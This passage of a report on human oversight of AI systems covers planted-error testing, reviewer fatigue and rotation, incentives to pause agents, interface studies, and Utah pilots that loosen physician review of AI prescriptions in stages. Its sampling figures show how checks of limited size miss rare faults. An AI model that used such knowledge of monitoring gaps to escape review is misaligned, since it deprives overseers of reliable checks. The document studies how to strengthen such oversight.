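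A ban on other duties and a limit on machines per attendant address different problems, so neither can replace the other. An attendant with only three machines may miss a skipped scan while restocking shelves, and an attendant with no other duties still can't watch nine machines at once. In an office, the reviewer's own work is the equivalent of restocking. A lawyer who checks an AI system's contracts between client meetings has divided attention even if there are only two contracts a day.

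If a law required measured performance, employers would find it harder to comply just by putting someone in place. The law could also let them choose their methods. A shop with excellent cameras, for example, could have six machines per attendant if it still caught enough missed scans. American tests for reactor operators come closer to this than any of the three laws, although passing a scheduled test doesn't prove that an operator will be alert on an ordinary night.

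A rule that requires employers to test reviewers with planted errors would need safeguards. An employer that designs its own test can make the errors easy to spot, and one that reports only errors caught can improve its score by telling reviewers to reject nearly everything. The regulator would have to approve the test cases and count false alarms too. Small firms might find the tests expensive, so a law could require them only for decisions where a missed error does serious harm and use simpler rules elsewhere.

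Much of the information needed to judge checkout laws may already exist. Shops count their stock and know how many transactions go through each kind of till, although they can't always tell where a loss occurred. The City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* page says the council will review that city's law in 2027. If shops gave the council figures for their losses, staff hours and waiting times from before and after April 2026, along with figures from similar shops in nearby cities without such a law, the review could come much closer to showing whether the ratio helped.

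## Ways of designing AI oversight jobs that have been tried

Even a well-written law leaves employers to decide what a reviewer does. Researchers, airports and companies have tried or proposed several ways to improve the reviewer's job. The best evidence comes from airport security, where staff search X-ray images for threats that rarely appear.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | What the case for it rests on | Main cost |
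|---|---|---|---|
| Planting known errors | Real errors are rare, and nobody counts the missed ones | Field data from an airport | Making realistic errors and removing them safely |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Reviewers go along with the AI | Laboratory evidence | About as much time as doing the work |
| Scheduled work without the AI | Fallback skill fades | Indirect field data, mainly from pilots | Lower output |
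| Time limits and rotation | Attention fades | Field and laboratory data from airport screeners | Changeovers and extra staff |
| Longer training | Reviewers don't know what to look for | Field data, partly self-reported | Paid hours |
| Power to stop the system without penalty | Reviewers suspect a problem but let it pass | Reasoning about incentives, no test | Unnecessary stops |
| A better interface | Boredom, isolation, no visible results | One small field study and some workshops | Development time |
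| Oversight that loosens in stages | Checking everything costs too much to continue | Field trials still under way | Faults that fall outside the sample |

### Planted errors

Most reviewers rarely encounter errors and almost never hear about the ones they missed. An employer can address both problems by planting known errors. Schwaninger and Wales trace this idea, which predates airport security, to psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected factory goods.

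Many airports now use a version called threat image projection, which works like this:

1. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. It does this for 1% to 4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
3. The system immediately reveals whether the item was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag itself.
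4. The system records whether the screener caught or missed each fake.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many planted images it takes to distinguish skill from luck. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences in performance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, they recommend at least 0.8.

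More images raise reliability in a predictable way. If the present reliability is r and a screener sees k times as many images, it becomes

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

Doubling the number from 100 to 200 therefore raises reliability from 0.7 to 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82.

If one of the 40 AI-written documents a reviewer reads each day contains a planted error, the reviewer would take about five months to complete 100 tests and ten months to complete 200. Ten reviewers together would complete 200 tests in a month, which is enough to estimate how many errors the team catches but not to rank its members.

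Buser and colleagues also checked whether screeners' scores on the planted images predict how well they find real prohibited items. The airport regularly ran covert tests in which people carried such items through security, and screeners found 79% of those hidden in bags. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item.

Screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone finds 90% of real threats. This may be partly because some planted images look artificial. In an earlier study, screeners considered about a third of them unrealistic. Scores at the airport also rose over the four years, either because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year to make it harder for screeners to recognise them.

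All the screeners saw planted images, so the study can't show whether planting makes people more alert. It is good field evidence only for planting as a way to measure detection. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only ever meet fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no fake. This is one reason they want airports to continue the covert tests.

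An employer that uses this method on AI output has to pay an expert to invent convincing mistakes. It also needs software that automatically removes every planted mistake the reviewer misses, as the airport's system does, because a fake dose left in a patient's record, for example, could kill someone.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers usually see the AI's answer first, which makes them more likely to agree with it. An employer can instead have reviewers record their own decision before the software shows them the AI's answer, then look again at any case where the two differ.

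The order in which the person and the system judge matters because their agreement is good evidence only if the two judgements are independent. Faas and colleagues use Baum and Laux's distinction between arrangements in which the person and the system judge separately and those in which the system's output partly shapes the person's judgement. The reviewer's agreement adds little evidence in the second kind.

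Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer working alone gets 10% wrong, independently of the AI. Comparing their answers exposes 45 of the AI's 50 mistakes. But the reviewer will also disagree with the AI in 95 cases where the AI was right, so the AI is wrong in only about a third of the 140 disagreements. A reviewer who always insisted on their own answer would therefore make the results worse, so they have to reconsider each disputed case carefully. In practice, the method would expose fewer than 45 mistakes, because the AI and the reviewer tend to get the same hard cases wrong.

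The evidence comes from the laboratory. Faas and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on "cognitive forcing", which means making people think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI, but participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An employer that chooses tools by asking staff what they like might therefore reject the ones that help.

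The method is also slow. Suppose a case takes ten minutes to decide from scratch and three minutes to review with the AI's answer visible, and comparing two finished answers takes one minute. For 100 cases:

| Arrangement | Minutes |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 |
| Reviewer sees the AI's answer first | 300 |
| Reviewer judges first in 10 random cases | 380 |
| Reviewer judges first in every case | 1,100 |

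If reviewers judge every case before seeing the AI's answer, the work takes longer than it would without AI. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis, but not for most office work. Having reviewers judge first in a random tenth of cases preserves most of the time saved. The other 90% of cases lack this safeguard, but the employer gets an estimate of how often the AI and the reviewer disagree, and the reviewer gets some practice.

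### Scheduled work without the AI

Regularly working without the AI is meant to keep workers able to do the job if it fails. American law already requires pilots and reactor operators to practice their skills. An office could switch the AI off one day a week, or handle some cases without it every day.

The evidence for this is indirect. The flying tests linked recent practice to accuracy, but pilots who practise more may differ in other ways.

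In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors had regular days without AI, but their detection rate on those days still fell, though not necessarily because they had lost skill. Employers therefore can't assume that AI-free days will preserve a skill. Doctors also seldom learn which growths they missed, so a day without AI gives them practice but little feedback.

Exercises with known answers give overseers feedback on their decisions. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. A claims office could give its clerks old disputed claims whose outcomes it knows. This would take them away from current claims for an hour or two, but wouldn't slow their work for the rest of the week. The employer would have to check that the old claims are as varied as the current ones.

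### Time limits and rotation

In the European Union, airport screeners may examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. They then take a ten-minute break or move to another checkpoint job, such as searching bags by hand. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) suspects that the limit comes from laboratory research on vigilance, like Mackworth's, rather than from tests with real bags. Buser reports two studies that tested the limit.

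In one laboratory study, 71 professional screeners examined images of bags for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones over the hour, and the breaks made no difference to accuracy, but the group without breaks reported more distress. At least one bag in eight contained a threat, far more than at an airport, so the hour was probably less monotonous than a real shift.

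The second study ran for four months at an airport, where 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. They could stop earlier if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. They caught fewer planted threats as a session went on, but only when they were examining many images a minute. Whatever the workload, they also made decisions faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search as time passed. Buser concludes that regulators could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

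This is better evidence for letting screeners choose to work longer than for requiring them to. Because tired screeners could stop, the longest sessions were probably those in which people still felt alert. Differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in whether they caught a planted threat, compared with 1.8% for session length, workload and the other conditions that Buser measured.

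The results suggest limiting the pace of AI oversight work as well as the time people spend on it. A 30-minute limit won't help much if an agent sends 200 requests in that time. Anthropic's testers became less careful as the number of requests grew, so an employer might also limit approvals per session, although the experiment can't show what that limit should be.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and training to recognise fatigue for people who oversee AI agents, but they don't test either. Rotation seems most useful when people alternate oversight with productive work. For example, a programmer who reviews an agent's code in the morning and writes code in the afternoon gets a change of task and some practice, neither of which comes from switching to another agent's approval queue.

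Rotation takes time. Airports became interested in longer sessions partly because screeners in remote rooms lose time walking to and from the checkpoint. An office reviewer may instead need several minutes to remember what each agent was doing.

### Longer training

An ECR Retail Loss survey found that checkout attendants with longer training felt better able to cope, but it didn't measure whether they caught more errors. Airport screeners are tested on what they catch. Many train with software that shows them X-ray images and makes the task harder as they improve, and Schwaninger and Wales report better performance after a year of such training. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over four years, possibly because of training, experience, better recruitment and familiarity with the images.

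Training people to find particular faults is different from warning them about automation bias. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that neither training nor instructions had prevented automation bias, even in experts. So a lecture about overtrusting the AI is unlikely to achieve much. An employer would probably do better to have new reviewers search real output for the mistakes the system tends to make, and tell them immediately what they missed.

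This kind of training also goes out of date. A new version of an AI system may stop making the mistakes that reviewers learned to spot and start making others. The employer then has to pay for new exercises, just as the airport has to replace its images.

### Power to stop without penalty

A well-trained reviewer may suspect that something is wrong and still let it pass. Faas and colleagues, drawing on work by Sterz and others, explain that effective oversight depends on what overseers know about the system, what they can change, whether they can stay focused on the task, and what motivates them. A right to stop the system gives overseers a way to change what happens. Protection from punishment affects their motivation, because a reviewer who loses pay or a good rating after a false alarm will learn to wait for certainty.

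Suppose it costs $200 to pause an agent and check what it is doing, and $10,000 if a fault gets through. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%. But if the manager treats an unnecessary pause as seriously as a missed fault, the reviewer has a reason to pause only when a fault is more likely than not. The reviewer would then let the agent continue when the chance of a fault is between 2% and 50%, even though the employer would want a check.

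In return, the employer has to accept many unnecessary pauses. When the chance of a fault is 2%, 49 of every 50 pauses are unnecessary. Some reviewers might also use the protection to avoid making decisions at all. The employer could check for this by planting some cases with errors and some without, and seeing whether a reviewer pauses more often on the ones with errors.

This argument about incentives is untested. An employer could test it directly by giving written protection to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted faults and how many sound cases each group stopped. Until someone does this, an employer can't know how much of the reviewers' silence comes from fear of punishment, because some reviewers may not notice the fault.

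### Workshops on what reviewers need

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with experience of marking students' work to oversee an AI system that marked it. They worked in four groups, two from computer science and two from psychology. Each person received two exercises with 41 answers each, the AI's marks and a model solution, and had 20 minutes to check the marks.

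Most of the markers started by marking everything again. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, so they couldn't finish, and many found the work frustrating. One objected that you still had to read and assess everything and then compare it with your own marks. Another said the page looked like an exam to be marked, so they fell back into old habits.

Participants checking an AI's marking of students' answers later suggested reviewing only some of them, such as answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and those from students who had narrowly failed. One participant who looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly enjoyed the task more than others in the group. A colleague who looked for undeserved marks felt guilty about taking them away. An employer that only asks reviewers to find people who were given too much may therefore make the job needlessly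 unpleasant.

The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. They wanted to understand their role and the AI's weaknesses, do meaningful work, and have contact with other people. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each answer because it would tempt reviewers to mark everything again. Others added confidence scores, reminders to take a break, or a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers. One group wanted an animated penguin that smiled at good answers. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues warn that a humanlike AI may be pleasant to work with but could increase bias.

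Some of these ideas could leave serious errors unchecked. If reviewers check only the answers the AI is least confident about, they will never see its confident mistakes. They would also need to check a few randomly chosen answers. The workshops show what reviewers want, but not which design works, because they didn't measure how many wrong marks anyone found.

### Three months with a redesigned interface

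In their study published in October 2026, Faas and colleagues tried some of these ideas in a real job. The eight tutors described earlier, who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students, used an ordinary interface for the first two months. The researchers attended their weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and 12 weeks, and gave them four questionnaires. In week nine they made six changes at once:

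| Change | What tutors could do or see | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose conversations, for example by length | Popular, and made the work less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Show an interesting conversation to the other tutors | Popular, and created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Read comments on their own reviews | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Changed AI behaviour | See the assistant follow their earlier comments, with shorter explanations and hints that gave less away | Welcome, but happened only once |
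| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Write to the student concerned | Some used it to correct problems directly, but students couldn't reply |

Between the last two questionnaires, all but one tutor gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers clear goals and feedback on their work. However, all but one gave the same or lower ratings for how sociable the task was, even though they liked sharing conversations. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new feature may have made tutors more aware of how little contact they had. Ratings of how manageable the work was fell slightly, perhaps because exams were approaching.

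The study had eight tutors, about three weeks of use and no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the six changes from one another or from the effect of the end of term. It also measured how the work felt but not how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. The filter could make the work feel better but lead tutors to catch fewer mistakes if they choose short or amusing conversations and leave the dull ones unread.

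The tutors still didn't know whether their comments mattered, and an interface couldn't fix that. A screen can show reviewers the effect of their work only if someone lets that work have an effect.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for a good answer. One noticed that they had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Better software could show tutors where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that somebody with responsibility for the assistant must decide how it should behave. Otherwise, the decision is left to whichever tutor opens the conversation. The lack of a standard also limits the use of planted errors, because people must first agree on what counts as an error.

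Several of the tutors also liked reviewing the assistant's answers because they learned from them. Faas and colleagues caution that people who learn their subject from the system they review may lose some of the independent judgement that makes their review useful.

### Loosening oversight in stages

All of these measures cost money for as long as people check the AI's work, so companies want to check less once a system has proved itself. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes, the oversight has three stages:

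1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

The first change matters because the physician can prevent a bad prescription in the first stage, but in the second, the patient may already be using the cream when the physician finds the mistake. That risk is easier to accept for acne than for heart disease, and the short list of treatments further limits the harm.

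The service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician costs $150 an hour and takes two minutes to review a case, a single review uses up a month's fee, which explains why the later stages are attractive.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla sets a 12-month pilot, with possible extensions. It relaxes certain rules for the company but states that Utah does not endorse the company's use of AI. Patients who are physically harmed can still take legal action under any law the agreement doesn't expressly waive.

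How much can 100 or 500 patients reveal? If each case has a probability p of containing a fault, the chance that a case is sound is 1 − p. The chance that n independent cases are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of cases contain a fault, a reviewer who checks 50 cases has a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of finding at least one, and one who checks 300 has a 95% chance. The table assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault.

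| Fault rate | 50 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 40% | 63% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 39% |

The first 100 patients should therefore expose a system that is often wrong, but they provide much weaker evidence about rarer faults. A system that is wrong 3% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes with those patients. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, such as one involving an unusual allergy, would probably not appear even among the first 500.

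Reviewers also miss faults. If they recognise only a share s of them, p in the formula becomes p × s. The radiologists in the earlier mammogram study missed 30% of cancers during routine work. If physicians missed 30% of Nolla's faults, 300 cases would reveal a 1% fault rate 88% of the time instead of 95%. If they recognised only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the figure would be 34%. Planted errors would help by measuring s, which affects how strongly a clean result suggests that faults are rare.

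In the third stage, the size of the weekly sample determines how quickly a new problem is found. Checking 300 cases at ten a week would take 30 weeks. If the system treated 200 patients a week, a 1% fault rate would lead to about 60 faulty prescriptions in that time. At 50 cases a week, the check would take six weeks, and there would be about 12 faulty prescriptions. The sample must be random, because the calculation would not hold if the company or the AI chose the cases.

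Another Utah pilot uses Doctronic's software to renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and about 10% of later renewals are randomly sampled. Reviewing each class separately is a sensible refinement, since good decisions about one drug are weak evidence about decisions on another. If 1% of renewals were faulty, 250 cases would include at least one fault 92% of the time.

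Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's renewal recommendations in the first five months, though the sample was small. The figure doesn't show who was right in the other 9%. Many physicians have doubts about the pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

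An agreement rate like this is a reason to make each stage depend on results as well as on the number of cases. The company and the state could agree in advance how many faults, and how serious, would send the system back a stage. Stopping at the first fault would be too strict, because a system with a 1% fault rate will almost certainly make one within 500 cases, and physicians make mistakes too. A major software update should also send the system back a stage, because the first 500 acne patients got their advice from a different version.
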